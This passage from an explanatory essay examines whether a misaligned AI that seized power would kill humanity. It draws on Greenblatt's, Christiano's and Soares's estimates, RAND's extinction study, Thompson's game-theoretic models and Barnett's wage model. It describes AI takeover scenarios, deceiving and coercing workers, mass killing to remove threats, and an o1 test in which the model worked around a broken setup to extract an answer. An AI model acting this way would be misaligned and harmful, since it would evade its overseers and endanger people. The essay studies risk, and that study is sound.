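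An AI could also apply the rule to some people and not others. It might gain a lot by killing the few thousand people best able to stop it while everyone else kept the power on. Each additional death would usually reduce the threat by less. A farmer in a remote valley can't build a superintelligence or bomb a data centre, so an AI that killed only for its own safety would have little reason to seek him out. His descendants might rebuild an advanced civilization, but by then the AI would probably be far too strong for them to threaten. The threat motive therefore explains mass death better than it explains extinction.

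### Why weaker AIs might kill more people

Greenblatt argues that a less powerful AI might have to kill a larger share of humanity, because it would otherwise be less confident of winning. Similarly, three frightened police officers are more likely to shoot someone while clearing a square than three hundred officers are. He thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. If industrial growth did not cause extinction, he guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Counting all causes, he expects about half of humanity to die if misaligned AIs take over. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

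A gradual transition could make an AI takeover less likely but deadlier if it happened. AIs might spend years in a middle range of power, where they could do without people but still had reason to fear them, whereas in a fast takeoff an AI might go from weak to overwhelmingly strong in weeks.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a fast takeoff has a 40 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover that kills 10 percent of people. Expected deaths are then 4 percent of humanity, or 320 million people. If a gradual takeoff has only a 15 percent chance of ending in a takeover, but that takeover kills half of humanity, expected deaths are 7.5 percent, or 600 million people. The gradual takeoff would have fewer expected deaths than the fast one only if its chance of takeover were below 8 percent.

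Deaths after the takeover could change the comparison. If industrial growth later killed another 40 percent of humanity in both cases, expected deaths would be 1.6 billion for the fast takeoff and about 1.1 billion for the gradual one. The gradual takeoff would be safer because the later deaths happen only if an AI wins, which is less likely when takeoff is gradual. So the deadliness of middling AIs weakens the case for a gradual transition but doesn't necessarily defeat it.

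Failed attempts to seize power could also kill many people. Greenblatt notes that the more rogue AIs there are, the likelier it is that at least one would benefit from killing on a huge scale. If ten rogue AIs each independently had a 5 percent chance of trying it, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would try. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity may well be too weak to succeed. Humanity would survive and learn of the danger, but millions of people might die. Greenblatt adds that precautions could save lives in such attacks even if they didn't prevent an eventual takeover.

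An AI might also have tactical reasons to kill fewer people. According to Greenblatt, sparing them could help it keep human allies during a transitional period. Someone planning a coup usually needs part of the army to cooperate, and soldiers are less likely to help if they expect to be killed afterwards. An AI that needed people to guard buildings, sign orders or repair machines would have similar reasons for restraint, at least until it could manage without them.

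### Whether an AI could kill everyone

An AI that wanted to kill everyone might not be able to. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether one could in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and described the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

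The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. They looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. They did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction if anyone survived.

Vermeer's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Some people would probably survive a nuclear war and might rebuild. The team could not rule out extinction through disease, but Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to find another way to kill them.

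Climate change was the clearest challenge to the team's hypothesis. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, because people could move to cooler places, even to the poles. But the team concluded that deliberate heating on a much larger scale could make the whole planet uninhabitable. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, an article on the technology news site The Sociable, quotes the report as saying it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

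In Vermeer's account, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but is not an absurd possibility. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. He opposes stopping AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. Instead he recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance and more AI safety research.

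The claim that an AI could cause extinction only if that were its objective is the weakest part of this analysis as a reply to the indifference argument. It may be true of the three dangers the team studied, but an AI whose industry kept growing could overheat the planet without aiming to cause extinction, and the study did not examine this.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, objected that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to these three methods, and that the team judged each method by whether it could kill everyone by itself. An AI might also use a method that nobody has thought of yet, but this is hard to test, and a commenter complained that the critics had not described a concrete alternative.

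The criticism about single methods is only partly fair. The Sociable quotes passages in which RAND accepts that a capable attacker might combine several methods, which could make extinction more likely. RAND also warns that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next, even a natural one. So the full report is less reassuring than its finding that each method would be very hard to carry out.

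The Observatory's main objection is that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to win. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people and was followed by the country's surrender. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to kill the rest, if it wanted to. It might not have to fight for control, since it could manipulate the news or steal money and hire people.

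This is a good argument about takeover, but it doesn't show that extinction would follow. Dutch leaders surrendered because they expected most of the population to live. People who believed an AI would kill them anyway would have less reason to give up. An AI that had secured power with few deaths would also have less reason to see the survivors as a threat. It would need some other motive to kill them, such as wanting the land they lived on.

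### What AIs still need people for

With present technology, an AI could not quickly kill everyone, because it could not meet RAND's requirement that it survive without human maintainers. The Sociable reports that the RAND team thought the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. The AI would then be unable to hunt down survivors.

Electricity would be the most urgent problem. Coal and gas power stations need regular deliveries of fuel, and grid operators have to balance supply and demand from moment to moment. Many data centres have backup generators, but their fuel would soon run out. Solar panels need no fuel and can last for decades, but someone has to repair the power lines and the equipment that converts the panels' output into usable electricity.

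An AI with a reliable power supply would still lose computers over time. If 5 percent of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would have about 60 percent of them left after ten years and 21 percent after thirty. Pumps, fans and cables would wear out too, and a single broken cooling system can stop thousands of working chips. A small AI might keep running for years by taking parts from idle machines, but it would need new chips to grow.

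Those chips depend on a long supply chain. The most advanced factories print circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to make. ASML needs lenses, lasers and thousands of other parts from firms in many countries. Chip factories also need extremely pure chemicals and engineers who can work out why a machine has started to produce faulty chips. An AI might understand the science better than any of those engineers but still have no way to replace a broken valve.

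This dependence protects people as a group, but it doesn't by itself protect everyone. Suppose 200 million workers could run all the mines, farms, power stations and factories that an AI needed, and each supported two other people. The AI would depend on 600 million people, which is less than 8 percent of humanity. It could get the workers to do their jobs by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Killing everyone else would disrupt trade and might provoke the workers to revolt, so the AI would have reasons to avoid it.

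### How robots could change this

Robots were nowhere near replacing this workforce in 2026. Epoch AI's figures from that April imply that manufacturers were making only about 17,000 humanoid robots a year. Factories also used more than four million industrial robots, but most stayed in one place and repeated a few movements. People installed, reprogrammed and repaired them.

To see how long the shortage might last, suppose an AI needed ten million humanoid robots to keep a small chip and power industry going without people. If production started at 17,000 a year and doubled every three years, the average rate Epoch AI finds for robots, making that many would take more than twenty years. If production doubled every year, it would take about nine. These estimates don't account for robots wearing out, and nobody knows whether ten million would be enough.

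Progress could be faster once robots do most of the work of making robots. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy, output doubles in about 1.2 years. Better AI could also make each robot more useful, because a robot that can diagnose and fix a fault may replace a technician as well as a machine operator. The Observatory thinks generally capable robots may not be far off. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI models are developing faster than people can anticipate. But software can improve much faster than manufacturers can build factories, so rapid progress in AI models doesn't mean millions of robots will arrive as quickly.

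A patient AI could wait to kill people until robots could do their work. In the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, the AI kills people only after it has built up a large robot workforce. Waiting would be riskier for an AI that expected its developers to replace it within a year, or feared that a rival would overtake it. Such an AI might try to seize power while it still needed people, and would then have to keep enough of them alive and willing to work.

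## What it would cost to spare humanity, and whether a misaligned AI would pay

An AI that had already won, and could run its industry without people, would have little to fear from them. Whether they survived would then depend on how much the AI had to give up to spare them and whether it cared enough to do so. It would have to give up the sunlight that Earth uses and lose some time by expanding more carefully.

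### The price in sunlight

Earth's share of the Sun's output is the area of the disc it presents to the Sun, divided by the area of a sphere that has the Sun at its centre and Earth on its surface. With *R* for Earth's radius and *d* for its distance from the Sun, both in metres, the share is:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI with a swarm of moving collectors could turn each one edge-on as it passed between the Sun and Earth, and would lose only this share. A fixed shell would lose more because its panels couldn't move out of the way. It would need a gap as wide as Earth along Earth's whole orbit. The gap would take up *R*/*d* of the shell, or about one part in 23,000, where *R* is Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the Sun.

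Both figures are calculated as if the Sun were a point of light. It is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth, so collectors close to it would have to leave a bigger gap for people to see the whole Sun. At Mercury's distance, the gap would be about one part in 70,000 of the swarm. But most of the light that passed through would miss Earth, and the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. The AI would also have to aim the swarm's waste heat away from Earth. If it did both, it would still give up about half a billionth of the Sun's output.

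### The price of delay

An AI that meant to spread through space would lose far more from delay than from giving up a little sunlight, since the Sun is only one star. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so every year some distant galaxies pass beyond the reach of anything that leaves Earth. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that a light signal sent now could eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, about 20 billion galaxies in all.

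That radius shrinks by about one light year every year. A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is about three times one part in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord's figure, used in the table below, is about one part in 5 billion, or roughly three galaxies a year. The share lost is much the same for ships that travel well below the speed of light.

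| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| One day | About half a trillionth |
| One month | One part in 60 billion |
| One year | One part in 5 billion |
| Five years | One billionth |
| One million years | 0.02% |

If the AI paused for a month early in its growth, its industry would then follow the same curve one month behind, and its first probes would leave one month late, so the delay wouldn't compound into a larger loss. The calculation assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, which Ord describes as the most widely accepted view but not a settled one.

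Greenblatt guesses in his notes for Redwood Research that keeping people alive would delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that AIs would lose well under a billionth of everything they could eventually reach. Christiano also thinks a month is more likely than a year, and estimates that killing people would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. At Ord's rate, that range corresponds to delays of between two days and five years, so their guesses about delay and lost resources are consistent. Neither shows how he arrived at a month, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on that figure, because even ten extra years of careful growth would lose an AI only two billionths of its resources.

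In *The precipice* (2020), his earlier book on threats to humanity's future, Ord argues that such small losses give people no reason to rush into space. A year's wait would make up for the loss if it improved the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion. The same is true of a patient AI, which might even gain more than it lost if it used the extra month to check its plans.

### Whether a low price is a reason to pay

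Sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, but Yudkowsky thinks this does almost nothing to protect people. In MIRI's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to $77 out of Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but he would do so only if he wanted to, not just because he is rich.

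The essay answers people who favour rapid AI development and say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky points out that if an AI did care about people, the solar system wouldn't need to be large for it to spare them. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. If their food were grown under lamps and crops turned 1 percent of the light into food, growing it would take about four times as much energy as humanity uses now. That is still a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

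An AI with modest wants might leave most of the sunlight alone even if it cared about no one. Yudkowsky doubts that AI companies would stop at building such a system. He writes that if one of OpenAI's models ran off to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build an energetic one as the easiest way to get its work done. As evidence that training produces persistence, Yudkowsky cites a hacking test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The computer it was supposed to break into failed to start, so the model found a way to start it and make it output the hidden answer. This shows an AI working hard at a task its testers had set, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would keep collecting resources after it had done what it wanted.

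Christiano agrees that an AI with no regard for people would have no reason to spare them. But he thinks that because sparing them would take so few resources, it matters a great deal whether the AI has any regard for them at all. Suppose *w* is the weight that an AI gives to human survival, as a share of everything it values, and *c* is what it would give up by sparing people, as a share of everything it could gain. The AI spares them if *w* is greater than *c*. If *w* is a millionth and *c* a billionth, sparing people is worth a thousand times what the AI gives up.

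People pay prices like this all the time. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that on many minor aims. They protect landscapes, avoid killing strangers they hardly care about, and respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A billionth is about $100,000 a year, which is less than a large donkey sanctuary spends in a year.

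The comparison of *w* with *c* works only if the AI values people as a share of the total, but it might instead put a fixed value on each life. A reader who replied to Greenblatt on the Redwood Research page imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as giving up 8 million stars, so the reader concludes that it might slow its expansion to avoid killing them. But Ord calculates that delay puts thousands of stars out of reach every second. At 5,000 a second, the AI would lose 8 million stars in less than half an hour, so it would leave a gap in its swarm for Earth but wouldn't delay its expansion by a month. An AI that values people this way loses more by waiting if the universe is larger.

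### Whether an AI would care in the right way

The main disagreement is therefore about how likely an AI is to care slightly about people, and in a way that keeps them alive. Christiano starts from humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. They care a little about what weaker creatures want, and he thinks they spend more than a millionth of their resources on it, even though evolution wasn't directed at making them kind. An AI's preferences will probably be as messy as people's, and the more preferences it has, the more likely it is that one of them favours people. AI systems also learn by imitating human writing, and their developers reward them for treating people well. Christiano could understand someone putting the chance that an AI would care a little as low as 50 percent, but not 10 percent.

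One commenter finds the human example less comforting, because people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Christiano replies that people kill cows for a substantial benefit and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small one, and that an AI would gain only a little from killing people. This is a fair reply about cows, but people kill insects for very slight reasons, and an AI might see humanity as more like ants than cattle.

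Soares allows that an AI might care about something connected with people, but he doubts that it would be the right thing. For instance, an AI could try to satisfy human preferences by granting every wish immediately, and only the most careful people might survive. It would also have to decide what a baby wants, and whether to let the baby grow up. He thinks there are so many ways to care about weaker beings that an AI is very unlikely to land on the one people need. Instilling even a little of the right sort of care would therefore take much of the same skill as full alignment.

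He also thinks that an AI might find something it liked better than living people. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish if that were the only choice, but he would rather spend it on helping the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI that cared a little about people might likewise replace them with copies altered to suit its tastes. This could happen even if sparing people took few resources, because the AI would rather use those resources on the copies.

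Christiano thinks that ordinary kindness is less fragile than this. When a creature clearly hates the help it is getting, a normal person tries something else. People can say that they don't want to die, and an AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human values to understand them. Soares replied that people might agree to each small change and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. Even so, the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might alter people rather than kill them. He put that chance at no less than one in a thousand and was unsure what his final estimate would be.

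What an AI cares about is also hard to infer from how nicely it behaves. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that behaves nicely 95 percent of the time isn't therefore 95 percent nice. A shop assistant may be polite to every customer because the manager is watching. So the good behaviour of today's AI systems is some evidence for Christiano's view, but it can't show what a system would do once nobody could correct it.

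The reader on the Redwood Research page also argues that a takeover would be evidence that the AI doesn't care about people, because developers skilled enough to make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have been skilled enough to prevent it from seizing power. He gives only about a 1 percent chance that an AI would spare people because of preferences it acquired in training. His argument is a good reason to lower the estimate, but perhaps not by so much, because developers could easily make an AI care a little about people and still fail to make it obedient.

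### Payment from aliens and distant agents

Even if the AI didn't care about human survival and living people had nothing to offer it, someone else might give it resources to keep humans alive. For example, the AI might expect to meet aliens, some of whom would trade resources for people. Keeping a few people, or a record of them, would then be worth the few resources it took. Soares considers this plausible but points out that the AI could scan human brains, store the scans and let the bodies die. The aliens might later bring those people back in some form, but anyone who doesn't think a scan is the same person would still consider them dead.

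A stranger proposal is that the AI might spare humanity as part of a bargain with agents it can never meet, because they are too far away or live in another branch of reality, if such branches exist. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because neither side can affect the other. Suppose a distant civilization can predict how AIs like this one reason. It makes some of what the AI wants in its own region, but only if it predicts that the AI would spare its creators. If the AI concludes that such civilizations are likely to exist, it may spare people in return.

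Christiano suggests a more direct reward using simulations. A civilization that survived its own AIs could run simulated AIs that believe they have conquered their creators, and reward the ones that behave kindly. A real AI would then have to consider that it might be in such a simulation. If it put the chance at one in a million, and the reward for kindness was worth a thousandth of everything it could gain in the real world, the expected reward would be a billionth of that total, about enough to offset the loss from a five-year delay.

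Soares finds this unconvincing. Distant agents could spend their resources on countless things, and he asks why they would choose humanity's survival over giant gold obelisks. He has also called the related idea that similar minds will cooperate across a large universe "mumbojumbo". The reader on the Redwood Research page gives bargains with surviving humans in other branches about a 1 percent chance of working, and present or future trade with aliens a 5 to 10 percent chance. He thinks trade with aliens would work only if the loss of humans in particular saddened them in a way that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for.

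Greenblatt's reply to the general worry is that even a tiny fraction of these agents might be enough, because sparing humanity would take so few resources. But he accepts that the AI would have to find this kind of reasoning persuasive, which isn't obvious. Nobody can test whether these agents exist or what they would offer, so any probability is little more than a guess.

### When slight care is not enough

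An impatient AI might let people die even if it cared about them slightly. Greenblatt has in mind an AI that would count a month's delay as a loss of much more than one part in a million, which takes very little impatience. If an AI valued everything 1 percent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose nearly a tenth of a percent of the total value by waiting a month. That is about fifty million times the loss from galaxies the delay would put out of reach. Greenblatt thinks impatience would also make a takeover less likely, because the AI would gain less from a victory that took years and would be more willing to accept a deal from people.

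In a race between AIs, sparing humanity could take far more than a billionth of an AI's resources, since any AI that slowed down would fall behind. Competition might also make AIs care less about people. As one commenter points out, AIs that are better at seizing resources will create more successors like themselves, and caring about people doesn't help them seize resources. Christiano thinks this pressure would be trivial because slight kindness takes so few resources. He is probably right if the AIs are patient and at peace, but in a race, kindness could put an AI at a large disadvantage. For kindness to survive, the AIs would have to learn to make reliable agreements before many generations had passed.

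An AI might also never get around to sparing people. People and organizations often neglect things they want to do and could easily do, because someone has to notice the opportunity, make a plan and carry it out. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely in AIs capable of running a huge industrial expansion. Another commenter suggests that even working out how much sunlight to leave for Earth might use more resources than the sunlight is worth to an AI. That seems wrong, since the calculation takes a few lines and the sunlight reaching Earth is thousands of times the energy humanity uses.

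Even an AI willing to use some of its resources to spare humanity might choose a way that takes very few. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them on computers. He guesses that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, while keeping people only as computer copies might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared very little about people might be willing to run the copies but do nothing more.

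### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt combines these considerations to estimate what would happen if misaligned AIs took over. He published the estimate in 2025, and Redwood Research still showed the same figures in August 2026. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years. He counts people who agree to become computer copies as alive, but generally counts those an AI copies or drastically alters against their will as dead.

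| Input, if misaligned AIs take over | Greenblatt's guess |
|---|---|
| The AI has at least a slight motive to spare people | 85% |
| A slight motive fails to protect them | 20% |
| The AI has a strong motive to spare people | 30% |
| The AI actively wants to kill people, or do something equivalent, and kills many | 8%, including 4% for extinction |
| Share of people that the takeover itself kills, on average | 25%, with a 5% chance of extinction |

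Greenblatt first multiplies the chance that a slight motive exists (85 percent) by the chance that it is enough (80 percent). This gives 68 percent, which he rounds to 70. A strong motive would often succeed where a slight one failed, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20 to 15 percent, which raises the result to about 72 percent. Some AIs also might not want to expand quickly, which brings the chance that people survive industrial growth to about 75 percent.

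That leaves a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. The expected death toll from industrial growth is about 30 percent of people. Of that, about 15 percentage points come from extinction, 7 from disasters that kill a large share but leave survivors, and 7 from cases where fewer people die.

The chance that some people survive industry, deliberate killing and the takeover itself is the product of the chances of surviving each, 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 percent. That implies a 22 percent chance of extinction, close to Greenblatt's rounded figure of 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he estimates that about 35 percent of people die, so the expected death toll is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half of humanity.

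These percentages are judgments, because no AI takeover has ever happened and there is no record of how often the winners spare people. The arithmetic still shows which guess matters most. The next table changes only the chance that the AI has a slight motive to spare people and keeps Greenblatt's values for everything else. It assumes that an AI without this motive kills everyone if it expands quickly, as Greenblatt believes, and that some people survive even when the motive fails.

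| Chance of at least a slight motive | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 21% | 50% |
| 50% (the lowest figure Christiano finds reasonable) | 50% | 68% |
| 12.5% (the middle of the reader's range) | 81% | 87% |

In the middle row, half of the AIs have no motive to spare people. If a tenth of those don't expand quickly, there is a 45 percent chance that industry kills everyone, and the other causes bring the total to about 50 percent. So changing one guess about an AI's preferences can move the chance of extinction from about one in five to four in five. Refining the estimates of how much sunlight an AI would give up by sparing people, or how long it would be delayed, would have much less effect.

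Yudkowsky and Soares would choose a number towards the bottom of the table. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of their book's online companion, says AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone, though it adds that the book's title doesn't claim complete certainty. Christiano thinks a takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. He also thinks that claiming death is nearly certain makes people worried about AI look unreasonable and adds little to their case.

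### A reply that reaches 89 percent

A 2026 forum reply to Greenblatt puts expected deaths from an AI takeover at about 89 percent of humanity. Its author thinks a takeover would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles leaves half the passengers alive.

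His best argument is that people wouldn't just wait while industry ruined their planet. If the oceans were about to boil, they would fight as hard as they could. They might win early on, but if they didn't, the AI would have a reason to wipe them out. Greenblatt mostly estimates deaths from industry and deaths from conflict separately, but on this argument the damage from industry could start the conflict. An AI that cared about people just enough to slow its growth might still not tolerate an uprising. The argument is weaker if the AI is too strong for any uprising to threaten it.

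The reply also argues that power stations, hospitals and armies can hold off a disaster for a while and then fail suddenly, after which deaths rise very fast. It also warns that a rogue AI might not weigh gains and losses sensibly. According to the reply, current AI systems that defy people have usually slipped into a confused or openly malicious character. An AI like that might kill people even if doing so left it much worse off.

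The 89 percent estimate depends heavily on how often a takeover would kill almost no one. The author gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. These figures cover all futures, including those with no takeover. He doesn't show how he gets from them to 89 percent, but they give that result if nearly all of the 63 percent are futures without a takeover. If half of humanity dies on average in the 8 percent of futures, expected deaths are 29 + 4 = 33 percent, and 33 divided by the 37 percent of futures with a takeover is 89 percent. If takeovers that killed almost no one made up 10 of the 63 points, the estimate would fall to 70 percent.

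## Whether trade or sanctions would restrain a misaligned AI

Rulers and merchants with no regard for other people often leave them alive, and sometimes fairly prosperous, because they profit from it. An AI that gave no weight to human lives might likewise spare people if they made something it wanted, or if robbing them would harm it. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, uses game theory in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) to work out when that would happen. He accepts most of the premises of the indifference argument. The AI he models cares nothing for human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get. A human government can punish it only in the first of his four games.

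### Four games between people and an AI

The AI in these games wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. In the first game, people can still punish theft with fines, cuts to the AI's electricity or the loss of its internet access. The AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. From best to worst, the AI's outcomes are:

unpunished theft > trade > punished theft

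People do best if the AI trades. Thompson solves the game by working backward from the last move, when people decide whether to punish a theft. They will punish it only if doing so harms them less than tolerating the theft. The AI foresees this, so it buys the zinc if it expects punishment and steals it otherwise. A government that could stop an AI only by shutting down the whole internet might therefore tolerate a lot of theft.

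In the second game, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other regions and people can move between them. The AI can trade, steal everything, or skim by taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals everything, people leave for good and take part of their productive capacity with them. The AI never trades, because skimming gets it zinc without paying. If it is patient enough, it skims year after year. Otherwise it steals everything once, and people move to a rival that takes less. Being able to leave protects people only if some rival wants them. It would not restrain an AI that wanted the mines for its own machines, because that AI would lose nothing when the miners left.

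In the third game, people face a single AI and cannot escape it. People who have just lost everything have little reason to produce more, so the AI has to choose between one large theft followed by years of low output and a moderate tax every year. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles in one place gains more by taxing the villagers than by taking everything they have. A patient AI would likewise choose the tax, which would leave humanity disempowered but not extinct. Thompson accepts that this could amount to slavery, but he thinks the AI would feed, educate and provide healthcare for its slaves if that raised their output.

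In the last game, the AI has no long-term stake in people and gets only one chance to take from them. People move first and can produce either a large surplus, which the AI would steal, or just enough to live on, which is hardly worth the energy of stealing. To get more zinc, the AI has to pay people before they mine it. It does so if the later delivery, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as ignoring people. If it is too impatient to pay, it leaves them alone and they stay poor. For instance, if ignoring them were worth 8 and the zinc 10, the AI would pay as long as the wait reduced the zinc's value by no more than a fifth.

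Thompson adapts this game from a study of bandits and producers in precolonial west central Africa. The AI in his game can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but a much stronger AI could also threaten to hurt anyone who refused to dig. It might also want the land they live on, and then having little to steal would not protect them.

He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot move to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted. If any of these conditions fails, the AI does better by leaving people something.

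### How patience protects people

In the second and third games, the AI holds back if:

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Here *S* is what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, *s* is what it can get in each later year, and *T* is what it gets each year if it takes a moderate share instead. The discount factor, δ, is how much the AI values receiving something next year, as a fraction of how much it values receiving it now.

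Suppose the AI can either seize 100 once and get nothing afterwards, or take 10 a year forever, starting now. With a discount factor of δ, the yearly income is worth 10 / (1 − δ) in total. If δ is 0.95, that is 200, so the AI does better by taking 10 a year. If δ is 0.8, it is only 50, so the AI seizes the 100. The two options are worth the same when δ is 0.9.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers propose building AIs that care only about the near future, hoping that they will be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns against this because he thinks a short-sighted AI would be a more destructive thief if it did become powerful. Both claims could be true, as in Greenblatt's account of impatient AIs. But even an AI with no natural lifespan could have good reason to take everything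 now if it expected a rival to destroy it next year.

### When machines would produce more than people

All this restraint depends on people yielding more for the AI than whatever could replace them. Suppose people yield the AI 10 a year, and machines on the same land would yield 30. At a discount factor of 0.95, the people are worth 200 and the machines 600, so even a patient AI gains by replacing the people.

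Patience can make replacement more likely. Suppose clearing the land and building the machines requires 300 at the start, after subtracting whatever the AI takes from people along the way. The next table compares the AI's options, again with invented numbers.

| Yearly discount factor | Seize 100 once | Take 10 a year | Replace people with machines | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 50 | −150 | Seizes everything |
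| 0.92 | 100 | 125 | 75 | Taxes people |
| 0.95 | 100 | 200 | 300 | Replaces people |

Only a moderately patient AI keeps people. An impatient one robs them, and a very patient one sees replacing them as a good long-term investment. Disaster can therefore happen without Thompson's three conditions, because an AI that has a better use for the land can destroy people without being short-sighted.

He discusses this possibility briefly in his conclusion. He writes that an AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to steal from them, but might still harm them as a side effect of its work. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But however much people want to pay, they may have nothing the AI will accept. They would find it hardest to bribe the kind of AI described in the indifference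 argument, whose industry ruins farmland or overheats the planet.

### Why comparative advantage might not save people

Thompson expects human output to stay valuable mainly because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than others would, even if the others are better at it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour but charges only $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing the return herself would mean giving up $500 of legal work. Similarly, a superintelligence might leave mining to people so that it could spend its computing power on something more valuable.

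But the lawyer doesn't have to give up any of her own resources to keep the accountant alive, while an AI might have to give up some of its own to keep people alive. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, point out that the outcome depends on which resource the AI is short of. If it lacks computer chips, it can gain by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. If it lacks energy, people's food and heating use energy it could put to better use, so it would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve. An AI might be short of chips early on, then have plenty of chips but too little land or energy after years of industrial growth.

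Matthew Barnett makes a similar argument about wages in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Comparative advantage means that both sides gain from a trade, but it doesn't set a minimum for how much. A person might gain a bowl of rice a week and still starve. He uses a standard model of an economy in which output depends on technology (*A*), labour (*L*), machines and buildings (*K*), and land (*W*):

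*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

If AIs can do every job, each new AI adds to the supply of labour. Investment can increase the number of AIs and machines, but not the amount of land. In this model, if labour and machines both grow by a factor of *m*, wages change by a factor of *m*⁻ᶜ. If *c* is 0.1, for example, a thousandfold increase in AIs and machines would halve wages, and a millionfold increase would cut them to a quarter, unless technology improved enough to offset the fall.

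Barnett thinks technology might keep human wages above subsistence for many years, but it can't improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In a human economy, wages can't stay below what people need to live, because workers die and those who remain become scarcer. If AIs can fill every vacancy, wages can fall to the cost of running an AI. He guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

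These odds concern wages rather than survival. People who owned land or shares could live well without working, much as retired people do now. But they would need someone to protect their property, and an AI that had taken over might not protect it.

### What happened to horses

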